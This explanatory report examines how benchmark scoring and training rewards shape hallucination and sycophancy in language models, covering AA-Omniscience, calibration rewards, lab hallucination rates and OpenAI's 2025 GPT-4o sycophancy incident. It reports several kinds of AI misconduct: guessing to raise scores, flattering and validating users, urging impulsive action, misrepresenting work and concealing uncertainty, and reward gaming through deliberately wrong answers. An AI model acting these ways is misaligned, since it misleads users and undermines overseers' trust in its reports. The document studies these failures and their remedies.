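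The Index penalizes wrong answers through a "non-hallucination" score, which is one minus the hallucination rate. In June, this score counted for 4% of the Index and AA-Omniscience accuracy for 8%, according to weights published by Artificial Analysis (2026). Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, which gave no credit for abstaining, together counted for 18%. In September the company raised the non-hallucination weight to 5% and the accuracy weight to 10%, and it kept both in the November version described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

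Five per cent is a small weight, but it is enough to reverse the incentive to guess within AA-Omniscience. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on the other 25. If it guesses on one of those 25 instead, a right answer raises its Intelligence Index by about 0.05 points and a wrong one lowers it by 0.1. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if it is more than about two-thirds confident, a stricter threshold than the test's own 50%.

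The weight can also change the order of leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current version of the test, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of only 11% and leads Fable 54 to 46 on right answers minus wrong ones. These figures imply that Carbon's accuracy is about 59%. If the Index gave the full 15% to accuracy, this test would put Fable 1.4 points ahead of Carbon, but the actual weights put Carbon 1.9 points ahead.

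Because the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get fully right, getting one more question right can slightly lower a model's Intelligence Index. Fable's scores imply that for every 100 questions, it gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and abstains or gives a partly right answer on 10. If it replaced one abstention with a right answer, its accuracy would rise by one point, adding 0.10 to its Index. But its 22 errors would be a share of 31 questions instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, subtracting 0.11. An Index that used right answers minus wrong ones would avoid this problem.

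Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026 and cut the test to 3,000 questions. It removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. The company now calls the main measure the net score, but it still deducts one point for a wrong answer. Most models score lower than on the first version because the questions are harder, so the new scores can't be compared with those from the launch.

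Most of the Intelligence Index still gives a model no reason to abstain. On seven of the eight other tests, which carry 70% of the weight, a model scores zero whether it fails completely or declines to try. Artificial Analysis defended treating these tests differently in its launch post, arguing that a model should never make up facts but that attempts that might not work are useful in other settings, such as coding a new feature. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, want even SWE-bench to state a penalty for errors. The company's position is more convincing when a failure is obvious, as when a program won't run, than when a user discovers the fault months later.

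When AA-Omniscience launched, the Index included three benchmarks from the 2025 survey: MMLU-Pro, a subset of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis has since dropped all three without first rescoring them. It removed MMLU-Pro in January 2026 in an overhaul that, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, added tests of the kind of work people are paid to do. At this rate of turnover, persuading the designers of the next benchmark to include a penalty may achieve more than campaigning to rescore an old one.

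### Confidence, fabrication and consistency

HLE-Diamond, the successor to Humanity's Last Exam, was an opportunity to stop rewarding guesses. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created it by reducing the original exam to 1,000 cleaner questions. The official prompt instructs the model to give its confidence in each answer as a percentage, which evaluators can use to measure calibration. If a model gives 90% confidence on a group of questions and gets 40% of them right, its calibration error on that group is 50 points.

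HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis scores it only by the share of right answers. A model that answers everything with 100% confidence scores the same as one that gives identical answers and labels which are guesses. Giving no final answer counts as a wrong answer.

Other tests penalize fabrication without giving credit for abstaining. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs outside the Index, models draft documents from source files. Version 1.1 gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This rule discourages padding a memo with invented details, but it doesn't encourage a model to turn down a task it can't do, because refusing also earns nothing.

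Google DeepMind has also blamed evaluation design for a persistent failure of language models, in this case inconsistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that standard benchmarks hide how often models fail at elementary tasks, because they measure whether a model succeeds on a single attempt or at least once in several. Their benchmark, released in November 2026, has 544 easy prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt requires the model to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

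The choice of measure matters even for a model that is nearly always right. If a model succeeds 97% of the time and its attempts are independent, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in four attempts but has only an 89% chance of succeeding in all four. The top five models in the study were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which requires consistent success across repeated runs and variants.

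Kelly and colleagues define reliability as consistently producing correct outputs. Expressing uncertainty can't improve a model's score on that measure, so the benchmark doesn't follow the hallucination theory's prescription. This is reasonable for questions this easy, since someone who asks a model to count mugs wants a number. But it means a lab can agree that benchmarks are flawed without accepting the theory's explanation of the flaw.

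### Penalties older than the theory

Examiners penalized wrong answers long before anyone had a theory of hallucination. Besides the JEE and the old SAT, Kalai and colleagues list India's NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics contests and earlier versions of the GRE. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should leave an input unclassified. His rule compares the machine's confidence with a threshold set by the penalties for a wrong classification and for none. Under the scoring in the 2025 preprint, Chow's rule gives the same threshold as the preprint, $L/(1+L)$.

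Researchers had also applied the idea to language models. Kalai and colleagues write that Wu and colleagues (2025) had already stated the penalties in prompts. Jackson and colleagues trace the AA-Omniscience formula to the 2024 paper that introduced SimpleQA. In it, OpenAI researchers suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer and then averaging the scores. Artificial Analysis set the penalty at one point.

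The scoring rule therefore didn't come from the theory, but the theory is probably one reason Artificial Analysis adopted it. Jackson and colleagues cite the preprint for the argument that benchmarks reward guessing and so reinforce overconfidence in post-training, and they introduce their index as a way to overcome this. The change is also specific, and its timing suggests that the argument about incentives made the old formula more appealing. The SimpleQA researchers had published their suggestion a year before AA-Omniscience, whereas the preprint appeared only ten weeks before it. Artificial Analysis may also have had a commercial motive, since a company that compares models benefits from a measure that separates those with similar accuracy.

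Artificial Analysis used only the simplest part of the theory, the observation that guessing raises a model's expected score when wrong answers aren't penalized. The scoring rule does not use the theorem about facts that appear only once in the training data.

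## Have labs trained models to admit uncertainty?

Artificial Analysis can penalize guessing only after a lab has finished training a model, but the lab can do so during training, through the reward in reinforcement learning.

The usual reward for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, has the same flaw as most benchmarks. An automatic checker gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

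### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a different reward. The team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in July 2025, two months before Kalai and colleagues posted their preprint. The model gives an answer along with its confidence $q$, a number between 0 and 1, and earns

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on judging weather forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

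Suppose a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the model claims to be certain, it gains 1 point when it is right and loses 1 when it is wrong, an average of −0.2. If it claims no confidence at all, it gets 0 either way. If it reports 40%, it gains 0.64 when it is right and loses 0.16 when it is wrong, an average of 0.16. In general, when the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

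$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The subtracted term is zero only when $q=p$, so the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues proved both properties.

Some earlier methods rewarded only calibration, so a model could score well by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The point for correctness removes that incentive, but only if the scoring rule limits the size of its penalties. The logarithmic score, another common choice, does not. If it replaced the squared term, a model that gave its best answer and accurately reported a 40% chance of being right would average −0.27, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. The deliberately wrong answer would score higher on average whenever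 the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The reward is closely related to the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Under a rubric with confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$. Multiplying both by $2(1-t)$ leaves the threshold unchanged. If the model answers whenever $q$ is above $t$, averaging over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives

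$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{if right}, \qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \quad\text{if wrong}$$

Damani's team used exactly these rewards, so their training was equivalent to training on open rubrics of every strictness at once, although the two groups started from different ideas.

### Does the reward work?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then used HotpotQA and six other question sets to compare models trained with the two rewards. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

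| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained only on correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as expected for a model that gives every answer with full confidence. Training with the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

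The reward accounted for most of the improvement. When the team only prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

On unfamiliar questions, the model's calibration error of 0.21 was less than half that of the ordinary model but still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Fine-tuning on example analyses of uncertainty before the mathematics training improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The experiments used a single small model, so they don't show how the reward would affect a frontier model that a lab trains on many kinds of task at once.

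Researchers are still building on the idea. *RL-ARC* (2026), published in October, also subtracts a Brier score from the reward for correctness, and uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. A lab would not need to rebuild its training process to try such a reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the MIT version as a drop-in replacement for the usual reward.

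This kind of reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. Since $p^2$ is never negative, an answer with an honest confidence never earns less than a refusal. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough, and either hide answers below that level or show users the confidence score.

### OpenAI's models since the theory

Three of the 2025 preprint's four authors worked at OpenAI, so OpenAI is the lab where the theory was most likely to affect training.

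OpenAI's models were already improving when the preprint appeared. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*, OpenAI had reported earlier in 2025 that o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses on PersonQA, an internal test. That was about three times the rate of the older o1. The successor to o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was the model that declined about half of the SimpleQA questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* claimed significant advances in reducing hallucinations across the GPT-5 family.

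GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a month before the preprint, so the published argument about benchmarks can't have prompted the change. Kalai and colleagues may have been making the same argument inside OpenAI before then, but o4-mini's bad result gave the company an obvious reason to act even without a theory.

The full-size GPT-5 was much less cautious on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within days of the *Nature* paper in April 2026. On that month's leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but its score was only 20 once wrong answers were subtracted. That means it got 37 of every 100 questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 86%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the new GPT-6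 Astra. All four results predate the October revision of the test.

| Model and reasoning setting | Reported | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | about 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | September 2026 | not stated | not stated | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | 4 more than Sol | not stated | 51% |

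GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it could answer more questions correctly. When it couldn't, however, it was slightly more likely to guess. The two models ran at different reasoning settings, so the rise in guessing from 81% to 92% may partly reflect how long each one reasoned before answering. Still, in the year after OpenAI's researchers explained why models guess, the company's leading models showed no sign of guessing less on this test.

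The fall from 92% to 51% is much larger, and both models used the same setting. Greater knowledge can explain only a little of it. If Sol got 57 of every 100 questions right, as GPT-5.5 did, then it got about 40 wrong and Astra got about 20 wrong. Astra's accuracy was only 4 points higher, so at most 4 of the 20 avoided errors became right answers. Astra must have abstained on most of the others or answered them partly correctly. Whatever Sol's actual accuracy, the reported figures imply that Astra gave over 40% fewer wrong answers.

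### Anthropic and Google

Google and Anthropic were ahead of OpenAI on this measure in the spring. On the April leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 on right answers minus wrong ones and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26, compared with 20 for GPT-5.5. Neither was among the three most accurate entries, so neither can have got more than about 56% of questions right. Gemini therefore got at most about 23% wrong and Claude at most about 30%, which puts their hallucination rates no higher than about 52% and 68%. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 17%.

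Since then, the gap between Google and Anthropic has widened. On version 1.1 of the test, Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, compared with 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's 51% comes from the earlier version, so it isn't comparable with these figures.

None of the researchers behind the hallucination theory worked at Google, yet Google's models were more cautious than OpenAI's months before Astra. A lab can evidently reduce guessing without employing the theorists. Google's researchers could have read the preprint, but the rates alone don't show whether it influenced them.

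### What has OpenAI disclosed about the cause?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. The theory of hallucination recommends changing the grading, but OpenAI doesn't link its change to factual questions or report whether the new grading penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions. The section on training describes reinforcement learning only in general terms, and the section on hallucinations reports test results without explaining what improved them. Neither section cites the theory or mentions rewarding calibrated confidence.

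OpenAI later wrote in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it had trained these two cheaper models with methods similar to Astra's, and that this carried over Astra's advances in factuality and other areas. OpenAI therefore credits the advances to reusable training methods and not only to Astra's size, but it doesn't identify the methods.

In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the error rate on an "internal hallucination benchmark" fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra. The benchmark appears to measure how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities, for example by claiming it can open a file when it can't, rather than factual recall. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" on which Astra was three times less likely to make this kind of error, which matches the fall in the benchmark.

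Other results in the system card suggest that Astra became more candid in general. In a test designed to provoke dishonesty, OpenAI found that Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra did. OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged Astra less often than Sol for several kinds of misbehaviour, including "concealed uncertainty".

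These results suggest another explanation for Astra's lower hallucination rate. OpenAI treats hiding uncertainty as a form of misaligned behaviour, grouped with deception. Training a model not to mislead users about its work could also make it more willing to admit when it doesn't know a fact. If so, OpenAI could have achieved what the theory recommends without using it. The theory predates the improvement by a year, but OpenAI hasn't described a specific enough change, or given a reason for it, to show that the theory led to the improvement.

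### Customers, courts and rankings

User complaints are a likely cause of the improvement, since OpenAI builds its main factuality test from them. Its researchers take past ChatGPT conversations in which people flagged a factual error, have the new model respond, and check for that error and any others. OpenAI reported that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially when it spent little time reasoning. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) still included a test of user-flagged cases.

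Unlike the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized, this test does not treat declining to answer as an error. But it measures only factual errors, not the useful answers that a model withholds, so a lab that relied on it alone could make its models too cautious.

OpenAI also had customers in mind when it advertised earlier improvements. In May 2026, it promised fewer hallucinations on sensitive topics such as finance, law and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 Instant makes ChatGPT smarter* (2026). In August, it updated the ChatGPT version of GPT-5.6 Sol "to be more reliable with facts", according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). That version differs slightly from the one OpenAI sells to developers, so the 92% rate may not describe what ChatGPT users saw.

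Errors in finance, law and healthcare are also the most likely to lead to lawsuits. The choice of topics is therefore consistent with concern about liability, though OpenAI didn't give that as its reason.

The new benchmark gave OpenAI a further incentive. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and 6 points above Sol. The non-hallucination score has counted for 4 to 5% of the Index this year, so the fall in hallucination rate from 92% to 51% accounted for about 2 of those 6 points. Without that drop, Astra would have been behind Fable instead of tied for first. OpenAI follows this ranking and included Astra's score on an earlier version of the Index in the launch post.

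Jackson and colleagues had cited the preprint when they explained why their benchmark penalized wrong answers, so the theory could have influenced OpenAI's training indirectly, through a public ranking that the company wanted to top. The timing fits this account only loosely. The Index had included the penalty since January 2026, but GPT-5.5, released three months later, still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may have made the main training decisions for that model before the penalty took effect.

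### The commercial case for guessing

A lab can have good business reasons to let its models guess. People use chatbots to get answers, and they may switch to a competitor if they are told "I don't know" but never find out that a confident answer was false. Many wrong guesses are also harmless. If a user is trying to remember the title of a film, a wrong suggestion wastes a few seconds, so a guess is helpful even when the model is only 20% confident in it.

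Accuracy is also easier to advertise. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the April leaderboard, but came third once the score subtracted wrong answers.

A lab could also decide to focus on search instead. AA-Omniscience tests what models can answer from memory, but a chatbot can often look up a fact it doesn't know. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, OpenAI wants models that are unsure to use outside tools, ask for help or stop responding. A model would then abstain only after the other options had failed.

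These arguments are weaker if a lab can adjust how readily a model abstains. A model with well-calibrated confidence doesn't need to be equally cautious for every customer. A legal research service could withhold any answer below 95% confidence, while a trivia app could show every answer. A chatbot could also give its best guess and say that it is unsure, instead of abstaining.

Calibrated confidence can improve accuracy too. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times, and weighting the answers by their stated confidence picked the right one more often than a simple majority vote. Reasoning about uncertainty made responses longer, averaging 249 tokens on HotpotQA compared with 92 for a model trained the ordinary way. When the team told the model to skip that reasoning, it used 113 tokens, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

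An adjustable threshold is only as reliable as the model's confidence estimates, which were worst calibrated on subjects outside its training. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 21 points, so a customer who set the threshold at 90% might receive answers that were right only about 70% of the time.

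## Did explanations of sycophancy prevent or repair it?

By October 2023, researchers at Anthropic had traced sycophancy partly to human ratings. The best-known case came eighteen months later, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. By contrast, at least one of OpenAI's models was already guessing less before the company's researchers published their theory of hallucination.

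### What researchers knew by 2023

In a 2021 blog post, Ajeya Cotra warned that a model trained on human judgments might learn to produce flawed work that appeals to its judges. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues found a version of this in language models. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which an imaginary user first described their views on politics, philosophy or language technology. Models trained on human feedback tended to pick the answer that matched the user's views.

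Real users rarely introduce themselves this way, so *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta with more realistic requests. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and it fell most for Meta's Llama 2. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who had written famous poems, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

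All five assistants were trained on human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in human ratings. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. The labels recorded how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Using only these labels, a statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthfulness.

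The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and compared the model's scores for truthful answers and for persuasive answers that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

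Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the team sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes and adopted their wrong answers less often. The selected answers were even less sycophantic when the team added a request for truthful responses to the reward model's input. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings were not its only source.

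Experiments tested this mechanism. It implied that giving more weight to people's approval could make a model more sycophantic, but it didn't let labs calculate how much weight was too much.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

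The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post-mortem describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs-based reward, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

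OpenAI's automated tests of the new version of GPT-4o looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some staff who tested it by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but did not identify the problem as sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

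Sharma and colleagues had anticipated the central mistake. They had found that people's ratings sometimes favour agreement over truth, and had urged labs to go beyond the unaided ratings of non-experts, but OpenAI added a new reward that relied on such ratings. The researchers' findings also suggest that the user trial failed as a safeguard because it measured approval, which the new reward had encouraged. They had not predicted that several changes, each apparently harmless, could together overwhelm the main reward.

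OpenAI could also have run Sharma and colleagues' tests, which had been public since 2023. The one in which a user says "I wrote this poem" might well have caught the flattery, though none of them covered encouragement to act impulsively. The explanation did not prevent the problem because no step in OpenAI's release process depended on it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its two post-mortems, OpenAI promised changes to training, testing and communication. Its later system cards offer evidence on most of these changes, up to *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August 2026 update to ChatGPT.

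| Promise in 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Train models away from sycophancy | A sycophancy score served as a reward for GPT-5 |
| Test for sycophancy before release | Results for GPT-5, but no sycophancy section in the August 2026 card |
| Test for related problems | New tests of emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025 |
| Improve automated tests | A trial check on realistic conversations before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking |
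| Explain small updates and their limitations | A full card for the August 2026 update, including results that got worse |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | No weights published for GPT-5's rewards |
| Block launches over bad behaviour | Unknown, since system cards cover models that OpenAI released |

The largest change to training came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI scored the model's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and rewarded lower scores during training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its replacement, gpt-5-main, and to 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The trials are better evidence than the test scores, because a model trained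 to lower its sycophancy score could do well on a similar test without improving as much in ordinary use.

OpenAI presented this work as a continuation of its response to the GPT-4o episode and didn't credit any research. The change is specific and addresses the cause that Sharma and colleagues had identified, but the public failure is enough to explain it. OpenAI had the research for 18 months without adding a sycophancy test to its release process, and it changed its training within four months of the failure.

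OpenAI also expanded its testing in other ways. In October 2025, it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced inadequate responses by 65 to 80%. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and automatically labelled the results for safety problems. This check could catch behaviour that appears in everyday use but not in difficult test prompts.

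In the August 2026 card, OpenAI reported that 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in simulated conversations about self-harm complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI acknowledged that the drop was statistically significant but released the model, noting that a trial with users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It had also trusted a user trial over a warning sign in April 2025, but that trial measured whether people liked the model, while the 2026 trial looked for bad responses.

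### When does training increase agreement?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, February 2026) gave a formal account of the conditions under which optimizing a reward makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. It came out after OpenAI had changed its training.

They start from the usual RLHF objective, in which $\pi_0$ is the starting model. If training finds the exact optimum, the new model is the starting model with each answer's probability reweighted by its reward:

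$$\pi_s(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{s\,r(x,y)}\big]}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of optimization, equal to one divided by the KL penalty $\beta$. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the rate of agreement is then

$$\Pr_{\pi_s}(A=1) - \Pr_{\pi_0}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\,e^{s\,r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{s\,r}\big]}$$

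The covariance is positive if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average $e^{sr}$ than its other answers. Training increases agreement if the covariance is positive and reduces it if the covariance is negative.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, and the reward is 1.0 for agreeing and 0.6 for anything else. At strength 1, the agreeing answers get a weight of $0.4 \times e^{1.0} \approx 1.087$ and the others $0.6 \times e^{0.6} \approx 1.093$. After training, the model agrees $1.087/(1.087+1.093)$ of the time, or about 50%. At strength 5 it would agree about 83% of the time.

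How often a model agrees after training depends on its starting rate as well as the reward. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards at strength 1 would raise the rate to 1.5%. A model that is nearly certain of the right answer rarely gives sycophantic ones, so training has few to amplify.

Weak optimization increases agreement if and only if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Stronger optimization gives more weight to answers with very high rewards, which can reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and 10% earn 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.5, and training at strength 0.2 raises it from 40% to 41%. At strength 1, the corrections that earn 5 get most of the weight and agreement falls to about 10%, so a lab that compared only average rewards would predict the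 wrong direction.

### From ratings to rewards

Shapira and colleagues also connect the reward gap to the raters. The standard reward model turns the probability that one answer beats another into a difference in scores, using the log-odds. For pairs in which one answer agrees with a false belief and the other doesn't, they define the raters' bias as

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{1-P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}\right]$$

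If the standard model fits people's choices exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward precisely when $B$ is positive. Raters would produce the gap of 0.4 in the example above if they chose the agreeing answer about 60% of the time in every such pair.

However, counting wins can be misleading. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet $B$ is about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. To know whether its ratings encourage sycophancy, a lab would have to measure how lopsided the comparisons are as well as which side usually wins.

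The bias could arise because raters favour supportive answers even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and reward answers that confirm it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. ChatGPT users who give thumbs ratings are judging answers to their own prompts, while the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test judged answers to other people's beliefs. If the conjecture is right, that test's results understate the risk of using thumbs ratings as a reward.

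Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions to which Sharma's team had added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had another model generate several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

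### The smallest correction

The same mathematics leads to a remedy. Among all the models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, Shapira and colleagues identified the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. A lab could reach it by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{sr}\mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{sr}\mid A=0]}\right\}$$

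In the worked example, a $\lambda$ of 0.4 lowers the reward for agreeing from 1.0 to 0.6, and agreement stays at 40%. Answers within each group keep their ranking, so training can still favour clearer or more useful ones.

The guarantee is modest, since a model that agreed 40% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. The lab must also know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Any automatic detector will make mistakes, for example when a user only implies a belief or an answer endorses it by omission, and the model may learn to exploit those mistakes. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents agreement from increasing on average.

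They proved that the correction is optimal but did not train a model with it, and they don't report that any lab has. The nearest precedent they cite is a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and selected less sycophantic answers as a result. OpenAI's sycophancy reward for GPT-5 is the same type of correction and predates the theorem by six months. OpenAI hasn't published its formula or explained how it chose the reward's weight, which the theorem would supply.

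### Sycophancy in late 2026

Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so a test that counts all agreement overstates sycophancy. In the October 2026 Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues count only agreement with claims that deserve correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages to elicit such agreement and sent them to 14 models, so the measured rates are likely to be higher than in everyday use. Sycophancy rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with Anthropic's Claude models among the lowest. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

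On average, the models inappropriately agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who welcomed it.

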